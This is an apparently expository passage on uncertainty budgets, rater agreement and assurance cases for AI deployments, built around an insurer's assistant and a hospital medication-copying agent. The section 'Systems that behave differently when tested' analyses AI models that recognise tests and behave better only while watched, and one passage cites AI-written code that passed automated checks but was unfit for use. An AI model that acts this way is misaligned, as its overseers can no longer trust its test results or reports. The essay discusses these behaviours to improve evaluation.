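Averaging probabilities across the readings also gives odd results. The average of the three conformance probabilities is 34 per cent, which is roughly the share of listed readings under which the assistant passes. If a fourth manager proposes a reading with a failure rate of 3 per cent, the average rises to about 50 per cent, although the assistant has not changed. No later evidence will reveal which reading was the true one, so the insurer has to choose one.

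A single number is therefore reasonable when the readings all fall well inside the limit or all fall well outside it. If they gave rates between 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, a uniform distribution would add an uncertainty of only 0.3/√3 = 0.17 points, and the assistant would pass under any of them. A single number is also reasonable when the reading is selected by chance. If the insurer assigns complaints at random to adjudicators with different standards, the failure rate has a real average and a real spread across adjudicators. Neither condition holds in the insurer's actual case, so the insurer has three measurands.

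Sometimes the purpose settles which one to use. In Mari's example, a piston has to pass through a cylinder, so an engineer should compare the piston's greatest width with the cylinder's smallest. By the same logic, the oval rod will not go through a round hole of 10.03 mm, although the rod's mean diameter is 10.02 mm. The third reading is right if the insurer bought the assistant to reduce repeat calls, and the second is right if it wanted to save employees' time, but "helps staff" could mean either.

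People can also measure the wrong quantity without noticing. *Challenges in the size analysis of a silica nanoparticle mixture* reports that some of the data submitted in a study to certify the particle size of a reference material did not represent the property the organisers had requested. If several teams test the insurer's assistant, some of what looks like dark uncertainty may come from the teams interpreting the claim differently.

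### Whether a general-purpose system can be fit for purpose

A general-purpose AI model can attempt almost any task described in words. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that nobody can currently certify such systems as safe for public services, using policing as their main case. Developers of a narrow system, such as one that matches faces, define the task and the correct answers before they build it, so they can calculate an error rate. A general-purpose model writes open-ended text, for which there is often no agreed standard of success. For example, a summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving out one fact, even if every sentence is true.

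They add that possible harms are too varied for any test to cover, depend on the setting, and are disputed. They think human review does not solve the problem, because to find an error in a long analysis, a reviewer has to work out the correct analysis independently, which is the work the system was supposed to save. They recommend pausing operational use in policing until researchers have suitable evaluation methods and findings for particular police tasks.

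Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a test of a task-specific system has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and that other evaluators can reproduce it. A general-purpose model has no such target, so evaluators test broad capabilities instead, which are often only loosely connected to performance on a real task.

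The earlier formula for a mix of demands uses the share of each type of demand, but a model considered apart from any use has no such shares. Its overall failure rate is therefore undefined, which is worse than being uncertain.

A deployment does have a mix of demands. The insurer can draw a random sample of last month's questions without listing every kind of question customers might ask. A claim about one deployment can be true or false even when the same claim about the underlying model would be meaningless. Wang, Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators concentrate on applications and their consequences.

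Relins and Birks reject one version of this reply. They argue that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose however narrow it looks, even if it only extracts fields from free text. That argument seems too strong for the hospital's agent, which does a similar task. Pharmacists can compare each copied list with its letter, so they can measure the failure rate whatever else the model could do. The argument is more convincing for a summary that influences whether the police protect someone, because experienced officers may disagree about what the summary should have included.

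The two sides are closer than they first appear. Relins and Birks write that each deployment has to generate its own evidence, and they think the standard for ending the pause is achievable. They would still disagree with a supplier about timing, since they want the evidence before operational use begins. Sampling real demands deals with the unlimited range of tasks, but it doesn't settle what counts as success.

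EU law uses the provider's description of a system to decide which tasks its intended purpose covers. The AI Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A system that serves many purposes still needs an intended purpose before anyone can classify its risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses and the system would count as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes it.

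Customers can also change the classification. If the insurer started using its assistant to rank job applicants, a high-risk use, it could take on the provider's legal obligations. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission published them in May 2026 as a draft for comment. They cover only classification, not how to test a system for every use that a broad description includes. But they give providers a reason to describe narrower purposes, which would make testing easier.

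### What happens when experts grade a vague quality

An obvious response to a vague standard is to ask experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. Each quality had a five-point scale with written descriptions. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

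The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Across all eight qualities, the values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. For the two that directly concern harm, agreement was 0.161 on likelihood and 0.186 on severity.

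The lowest value was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. According to interviews, they differed because the first gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, while the second was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

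Both definitions are clear, and a grader could check either one quickly. Averaging them gives a score that matches neither psychiatrist's judgement, as Jafari and colleagues point out. Recruiting more psychiatrists would make the average more precise without giving it a clearer meaning.

An intraclass correlation also falls when the responses are similar in quality, because the raters have less real variation to detect. The researchers chose three psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches, who may disagree more than three colleagues from one clinic would. The interviews and the lopsided ratings are stronger evidence than the correlations alone that the psychiatrists applied different standards.

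Other work suggests that agreement between raters depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed model replies on several outcomes. Their intraclass correlation was 0.82 for the study's main outcome, which placed each reply at a stage of recognition, but 0.37 for emotional support and 0.28 for psychoeducation. Careless rating is unlikely to explain the gap, because the same raters assessed the same replies on each outcome.

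In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found a similar gap when four raters, Caban and three language models, classified 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.83 on which agreement statistic each paper reported, which a reader can look up, but 0.54 on whether the statistic suited the study's design. The share of papers with an unsuitable or missing statistic ranged from 61 to 84 per cent, depending on the rater. The insurer has the same problem with its three failure rates.

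The insurer can look for this before its main test. Three employees could grade the same 100 drafts separately and then discuss every draft on which they disagreed. Some disagreements will disappear because one grader misread the draft. Those that remain probably reflect different standards, and the insurer should write down each standard as a separate reading of the purpose. The budget's row for variation between graders should cover only the disagreement left once everyone applies the same reading.

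### Five remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What the insurer would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permitted use | Allow only questions about payment dates and policy documents, where every reading gives a rate below 4% | Staff get no help with the other questions, and someone has to enforce the limit |
| Split the claim | Set a separate limit for false statements, corrections and repeat questions | Three budgets, and more chances to fail |
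| Report a result for each reading | Publish 2%, 5% and 9% with their definitions | The buyer still has to choose, and the supplier may advertise only the 2% |
| Adopt the strictest reading | Use 9% and reject the assistant | The insurer may lose a useful system |
| Decline to give a verdict | State that the claim is too vague to test | Delay, while staff may turn to tools that nobody has tested |

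A natural first step is to report a result for each reading, because the insurer can score the same 2,000 questions in three ways. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar practice in calibration, where a report may give several uncertainties for different conditions and the user selects the one that applies. If all the readings lead to the same verdict, nobody needs to decide which is best.

Splitting the claim makes sense when the failures have different consequences. A false statement about what a policy covers could cost the insurer hundreds of euros, while a repeat call might cost five, so a single limit of 4 per cent for both is hard to justify. Suppose the insurer sets limits of 1 per cent for false statements, 10 per cent for corrections and 12 per cent for repeat questions. The assistant now meets the limits for corrections and repeat questions but not the one for false statements,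 which reverses all three earlier verdicts. However, each added test gives a good assistant another chance to be wrongly rejected. If each of three independent tests wrongly rejects it 5 per cent of the time, it fails at least one 14 per cent of the time.

A more detailed definition also adds things to measure. Mari notes that a laboratory that defines a length at 20 °C must also measure temperature, which needs its own definition. If the insurer counts a failure whenever a customer repeats a question within seven days, it has to track customers for a week and decide when two questions are the same.

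Narrowing the use works only if the limit holds in practice. Say the highest failure rate on the permitted questions is 3.2 per cent, and the assistant fails on 20 per cent of other questions. If 5 per cent of the questions it receives are outside the limit, the overall rate is 0.95 × 3.2 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.04 per cent, which is over the tolerance. The insurer should measure how many such questions get through and include them in the failure rate.

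The strictest reading is safest when the readings are nested, so that any failure under a looser one is also a failure under the strictest. The insurer's readings are not nested. A customer who receives a false answer may believe it and never ask again, so the rate of repeat questions could be low even if the rate of false statements is high. To be strict in every respect, the insurer would have to count a case as failed if it fails under any reading. If every false statement also counts as a draft that needs correcting, the combined rate is between 9 and 14 per cent. A strict rule can also make the product worse. Under the stricter psychiatrist's definition of boundaries, a developer could raise the score by adding the same disclaimer to every reply.

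Declining to give a verdict is right when different readings of the purpose lead to different verdicts and nobody with the authority to choose between them will do so. Relins and Birks propose this remedy on a national scale, as a pause with stated conditions for ending it. The insurer should also state what would end its refusal, such as a signed definition of failure from the manager responsible for customers.

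### How to recognise false precision

A budget is falsely precise when its stated uncertainty is much smaller than the differences between reasonable readings of the claim. Suppose the insurer averages its three results and reports a failure rate of 5.3 per cent with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points. The arithmetic is correct and gives a conformance probability below 1 per cent. But none of the managers' definitions gives a failure rate of 5.3 per cent, and under one of the three the assistant almost certainly passes.

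A simple way to test whether a purpose is too loosely defined is to give the exact wording of the claim to two people who did not write it and have them grade the same 300 outputs independently. If one finds 6 failures and the other finds 15, their failure rates are 2 and 5 per cent, and the choice of outputs cannot explain the difference. If the budget gives a total uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points, it has left out a source of uncertainty larger than all those it includes combined. The reviewer should then ask both people to explain the grades on which they differed, to find out whether someone made a mistake, which calls for better grading, or whether they applied different standards, in which case someone must decide which standard to use.

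Another warning sign is a verdict that depends more on the wording of the claim than on any row in the table. If replacing "helps" with "gives correct information to" turns a fail into a pass, a more precise figure in the sampling row won't help the buyer. It is a similar sign if different teams' results keep differing as each team tests more cases.

A team can get good agreement between graders by choosing a definition that is easy to check but irrelevant to the purpose, so good agreement does not rule out the problem. Relins and Birks cite tests in which AI systems wrote code that passed automated checks but was often unfit for use. The insurer's graders would agree almost perfectly on whether a draft contains a spelling mistake, and the uncertainty in the resulting failure rate could be tiny. The reviewer should ask the people who rely on the system whether they would be satisfied with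 an assistant that met the team's definition.

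## Using the budget in an assurance case

Suppose the hospital extends its test to 2,000 letters and counts its scans. The agent's estimated failure rate is still 2.79 per cent, but the uncertainty is now 0.63 points. The conformance probability is 97 per cent, so the agent passes. The hospital still has to show that the test conditions will hold from April to June and that nobody has overlooked a more serious hazard. Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. If the argument is about safety, they usually call it a safety case.

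The approach comes from British industrial regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. In the 1970s, a British committee found that rules prescribing particular precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking, and were often out of date by the time they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Operators therefore had to assess their own risks and justify their own precautions.

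### Where the budget fits

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a test result, that helps show whether the claim is true. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. In Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking assurance cases, a step in the argument can have a sideclaim, which states the conditions that make the step sound. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider these conditions a common source of remaining doubt.

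The hospital's top claim might be that the agent is acceptable for copying medication lists from April to June, with a pharmacist checking each list. A short case for it could look like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The agent gets at most 4.0% of letters wrong under the stated conditions | The uncertainty budget, with a conformance probability of 97% |
| Conditions | Those conditions will hold in use | A contract that fixes the model version, and a weekly count of scans |
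| Hazards | The team has identified the errors that could seriously harm a patient | A hazard analysis by pharmacists, and records of past incidents |
| Serious errors | Those errors will rarely get past the pharmacist | Software that blocks extreme doses, and a trial with planted errors |
| Sideclaim | The four claims above are enough to justify the top claim | A review by someone outside the project |

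The budget supports only the accuracy claim. If the supplier changes the model in May, the budget describes a system the hospital no longer uses, even though its arithmetic is still correct. If nobody considered that the agent might put an accurately copied list into the wrong patient's record, the hazard claim is false, and no row in the budget would reveal it.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of using probability in an assurance case. An internal probability is part of a claim, such as a limit on the failure rate, while an external probability expresses someone's confidence that a claim is true. The budget's 97 per cent is internal, but a reviewer who suspects the budget leaves out an important row might have only 80 per cent confidence in the accuracy claim.

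### Putting a number on the whole argument

The hospital could estimate its confidence in the top claim from its confidence in each of the five parts. If it is 95 per cent confident in each part and treats the parts as independent, it can multiply these figures to get 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If the doubts may be related, it can add them instead. Five doubts of 5 per cent make 25 per cent, so its confidence should be at least 75 per cent.

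Both methods soon require near certainty about every part of an argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied them to part of an argument that an AI system would not help attackers carry out cyberattacks. To reach 95 per cent confidence in this fragment, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven components. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for judgements about future events, and the full argument would require even higher ones.

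Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use. Every extra claim lowers the result, so almost any large argument gets a low one. But an extra claim can be a reason for more confidence, for example if a second kind of test checks for the same fault.

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve more elaborate methods and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. In one example, an argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had eliminated one of them was almost worthless. The score for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell to 0.08.

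Another method calculated confidence in the argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. Reducing confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowered the result only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check the logic before calculating. They would reject an argument with a failed hazard or an untrustworthy list without scoring it. For arguments that pass, they choose a formula based on how the claims relate, then multiply the result by the confidence in the sideclaim. If confidence in the list falls from 99.9 to 85 per cent, their result falls from 89.9 to 76.5 per cent, while the method that Graydon and Holloway criticised gives almost the same answer for both.

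This deals well with the extreme examples but less well with milder ones. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas averages confidence across claims that cover separate parts of a problem. Claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the first into ten claims, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. That is true of test campaigns, but if a single proof covers all ten smaller claims, each could keep its 95 per cent, and the team would have raised its score just by splitting a claim.

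Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has trustworthy figures to put into these calculations and that there is little evidence the results are accurate. One supporting experiment used 31 master's students, whose repeated assessments of the same conclusion typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 categories on a five-point scale. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts reach similar results and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

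Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with reasoning rather than with trials of this kind. They treat the numbers as subjective judgements that supplement a review, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work is worthwhile. As an example of the harm vague words can do, they note that officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they acknowledge that numbers can do harm too. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

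A practical objection was that these methods might take too long. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three of them would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. The estimates assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes, and these judgements make up about 11 of the 13 hours. Judging the hospital's budget properly would take much longer than five minutes.

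For the hospital's decision, the critics have the better case. The hospital can defend the 97 per cent with data and a stated calculation, but an overall figure would mix it with guesses about the other four parts. It should report the budget's result for the accuracy claim and describe its doubts about the other claims in words. It could still use rough numbers to decide which doubt to investigate first.

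### How AI developers and governments use safety cases

Safety cases have become common in policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

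OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says that another member of the team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

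None of these documents seems to compare a measured quantity and its uncertainty with a numerical tolerance. The top claim in the UK institute's cyber template is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", with no figure for what is acceptable. The template does include a limit in one supporting claim, that people will detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. A budget could support that claim, with rows for the time to notice an attack, to trace it to the system and to shut the system down.

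Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could also make the top claim numerical by stating that the probability of harm above a certain number of lives or dollars is no more than some percentage. They leave the figures blank, and filling them in would give reviewers a specific claim to check, though estimating the probability might be much harder than choosing the limit.

Feakins and colleagues criticise most AI safety cases for a different reason: they concentrate on the decision to deploy, and depend heavily on testers having found no problem in a finished model. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case covers a system from early design until people take it out of service. The researchers point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. A budget for a final test is limited in the same way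 as most AI safety cases, since it doesn't cover how developers trained the model or which hazards they designed out.

### Failures too rare to measure

Suppose the hospital wants a separate limit of one in a million letters for tenfold overdoses that get past the pharmacist. The test would probably find none, so the usual formula for a proportion would not help. It would be better to work out how high the failure rate could be before finding none became surprising.

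If the failure rate is p and the letters are independent, the probability that n letters in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is at most one in a million, the hospital therefore needs three million letters with no tenfold overdoses. At 1,000 letters a month, that would take 250 years. With a specificity of 0.995, the judge would also raise about 15,000 false alarms, and pharmacists would have to check them all.

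Even a good agent could fail such a test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through three million letters without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is only 74 per cent.

The reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini made the classic argument about this problem in 1993. Critical aircraft systems may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Under a flat prior, the probability that the next m demands all succeed after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. A long failure-free record is therefore good evidence about a much shorter future period, but not about a much longer one.

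Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could make up for what testing cannot show. Good development practice, experience with similar systems, independently written versions of a program and mathematical proof can all help. But separate versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong. They concluded that none of this evidence could justify the extreme figures. Anyone who claimed those figures after a feasible amount of testing must have been nearly sure of them beforehand.

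More modest claims are possible. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can combine confidence from an argument with a record of failure-free operation to estimate worst-case future reliability. Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident that its dose-blocking software makes a tenfold overdose impossible. After n letters without such an overdose, the probability that the next n will also have none is at least 97 per cent, whatever the failure rate would be if the software were faulty. This estimate could justify expanding the agent's use in stages, but the hospital would first need good evidence for its 90 per cent confidence.

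Doubt about the argument matters most when the claimed rate is very low. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P_ok R_ok + (1 − P_ok) R_¬ok

where P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is correct, and R_¬ok is the risk if it isn't. Take a claimed risk of one in a million, 99 per cent confidence in the argument, and a risk of one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. More testing of the agent would help only if it also tested the argument.

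### Failures that nobody foresaw

The hospital could add a row called "unknown effects" to its budget. With an entry of 0.3 points, the conformance probability would be about 96 per cent and the agent would pass, but with 0.4 points it would be just under 95 per cent and the agent would fail. If the team has no evidence for either figure, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice.

The row is more credible when it is based on experience. Suppose the hospital has deployed ten similar systems and compared each predicted failure rate with the rate in use. If the differences imply a standard deviation of 0.5 points not covered by the stated uncertainties, that is an estimate of dark uncertainty. Including it in the budget gives a total uncertainty of 0.80 points and a conformance probability of 93 per cent, so the agent fails. If the predictions were usually too low, the hospital should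 also raise its estimate of the agent's failure rate.

This covers only unforeseen causes of failures already included in the measurand. Putting a correct list into the wrong patient's record is a different kind of failure, so widening the uncertainty of the copying rate does not account for it.

Barrett and colleagues found a similar difficulty in the cyber template. Nobody can test for attacks that haven't been invented yet, so the template relies on monitoring after deployment. But if reviewers doubt the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess the risk that remains, which again depends on the unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it.

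The hospital can test its resilience without foreseeing every failure. It could keep every original letter, practise switching the agent off, and measure how long pharmacists take to find and correct a batch of wrong records. These results would support a separate claim in the assurance case. If the hospital also wants a margin for surprises, it should widen the guard band instead of adding an invented row to the budget.

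### Systems that behave differently when tested

If an AI system detects signs that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, every test result contains the same error. Like a judge's bias, this error does not shrink with more tests.

Let p be the failure rate in use and b the difference that testing makes. The average result of n independent tests is then

y = p + b + e

where e is random error with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. As n grows, e shrinks and y approaches p + b. For example, if an agent fails on 6 per cent of letters in use but 2 per cent in tests, b is −4 points. After 100,000 test letters, the team would report 2 per cent with a standard uncertainty of about 0.04 points. More judges, prompts or scaffolds would not reveal the problem if the agent could recognise the test under all of them.

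*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) notes that measurers expect repeated measurements to agree if the thing they measure has not changed, but an AI system can change internally in ways nobody can observe directly. Stable results show that the system behaves consistently under test conditions, but they are not evidence that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

To estimate b, the team needs results from cases that the system cannot distinguish from real work. A graded sample of letters from ordinary use, like the shop's weekly one, would reveal a large difference in common errors between tests and ordinary use. If the system misbehaves only in a rare situation, such as when nobody is checking, the sample may never include that situation. The OpenAI guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, but finding no signs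 of this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Test-dependent behaviour weakens some types of safety argument more than others. Barrett and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is unable to cause harm, that safeguards would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to. Test-dependent behaviour directly undermines claims of inability and trustworthiness, because a system might hide an ability or behave well only while people watch. An argument from safeguards depends less on good behaviour in tests, although testers still need to know how well the system could get round the safeguards.

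### Clinical AI as a measuring instrument

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes treating clinical AI as a measuring system. Hospitals would use it only after someone had calibrated it and confirmed that it was fit for its purpose, as they already do with instruments. Developers would define the measurand, the operating limits, the uncertainty, the calibration procedure and the criteria for fitness. Reference cases would serve as calibration standards, and hospitals would recalibrate the system regularly and watch for drift.

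The proposal by Zabolotnii and colleagues covers a whole system, with fixed clinical rules, an AI assistant, a series of stronger models for difficult cases, and human supervisors. They suggest 16 measures, such as the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes. Under their proposal, the AI may at first only flag possible problems. With evidence of reliability, it may recommend actions for people to review, and with stronger evidence, it may take part directly in a few defined tasks under supervision. An assurance case could include a separate claim and tolerance for each stage.

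The proposal by Zabolotnii and colleagues is not yet a budget. They describe their measures as a conceptual framework and leave thresholds and validation for later. They think the usual method of propagating uncertainty fits the layers of their system naturally, but that method requires a formula linking the layers to a single result. Minutes of review time and the share of current data in a prompt have no obvious sensitivity coefficients for harm to a patient.

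Comparing the AI to an instrument also changes the measurand. In the hospital's test, the measurand is the agent's failure rate, but in this proposal it is the patient's state, which the AI "measures". That makes sense for a system that estimates kidney function, but less sense for one that drafts a message to a patient, because a message has no single true value. An AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a thermometer in a calibration laboratory.

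### Whether an explicit list is enough of a defence

A defender of the budget could reply to critics that even an incomplete budget is valuable, because other people can find the gaps. A score of 97.2 per cent doesn't show the assumptions behind it, but a reviewer can see from a table of sources of uncertainty that nobody considered handwritten corrections or a change of database.

Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence, but concluded that trying to do so can improve a safety case. Their checklist of possible doubts includes unexpected uses, interactions with other systems, and inherently unpredictable risks. They recommend that people outside the company look for flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

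The reply works best for omissions that a reviewer already knows to look for. A reviewer who has seen a scaffold update change a score will notice that the scaffold row is missing, but nobody will notice a missing row for an effect that is new to everyone. A system's test-dependent behaviour falls in between, because reviewers can know it is possible and still have no way to estimate its size.

A detailed table may also make reviewers less critical. Graydon and Holloway warn that numbers can make a result look precise and lead readers to trust it too much. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar danger, "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms a decision. Listing the exclusions beside the result, as the hospital did with handwritten corrections, should reduce this danger, especially if someone has to justify each exclusion elsewhere in the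 case.

An experiment could test whether reviewers find more omissions when they have a budget. Researchers could give two groups the same test report with several important effects left out, one group with a full budget and the other with only a score and its error bars. If the group with the budget found fewer of the omissions, the budget would be making the review worse.
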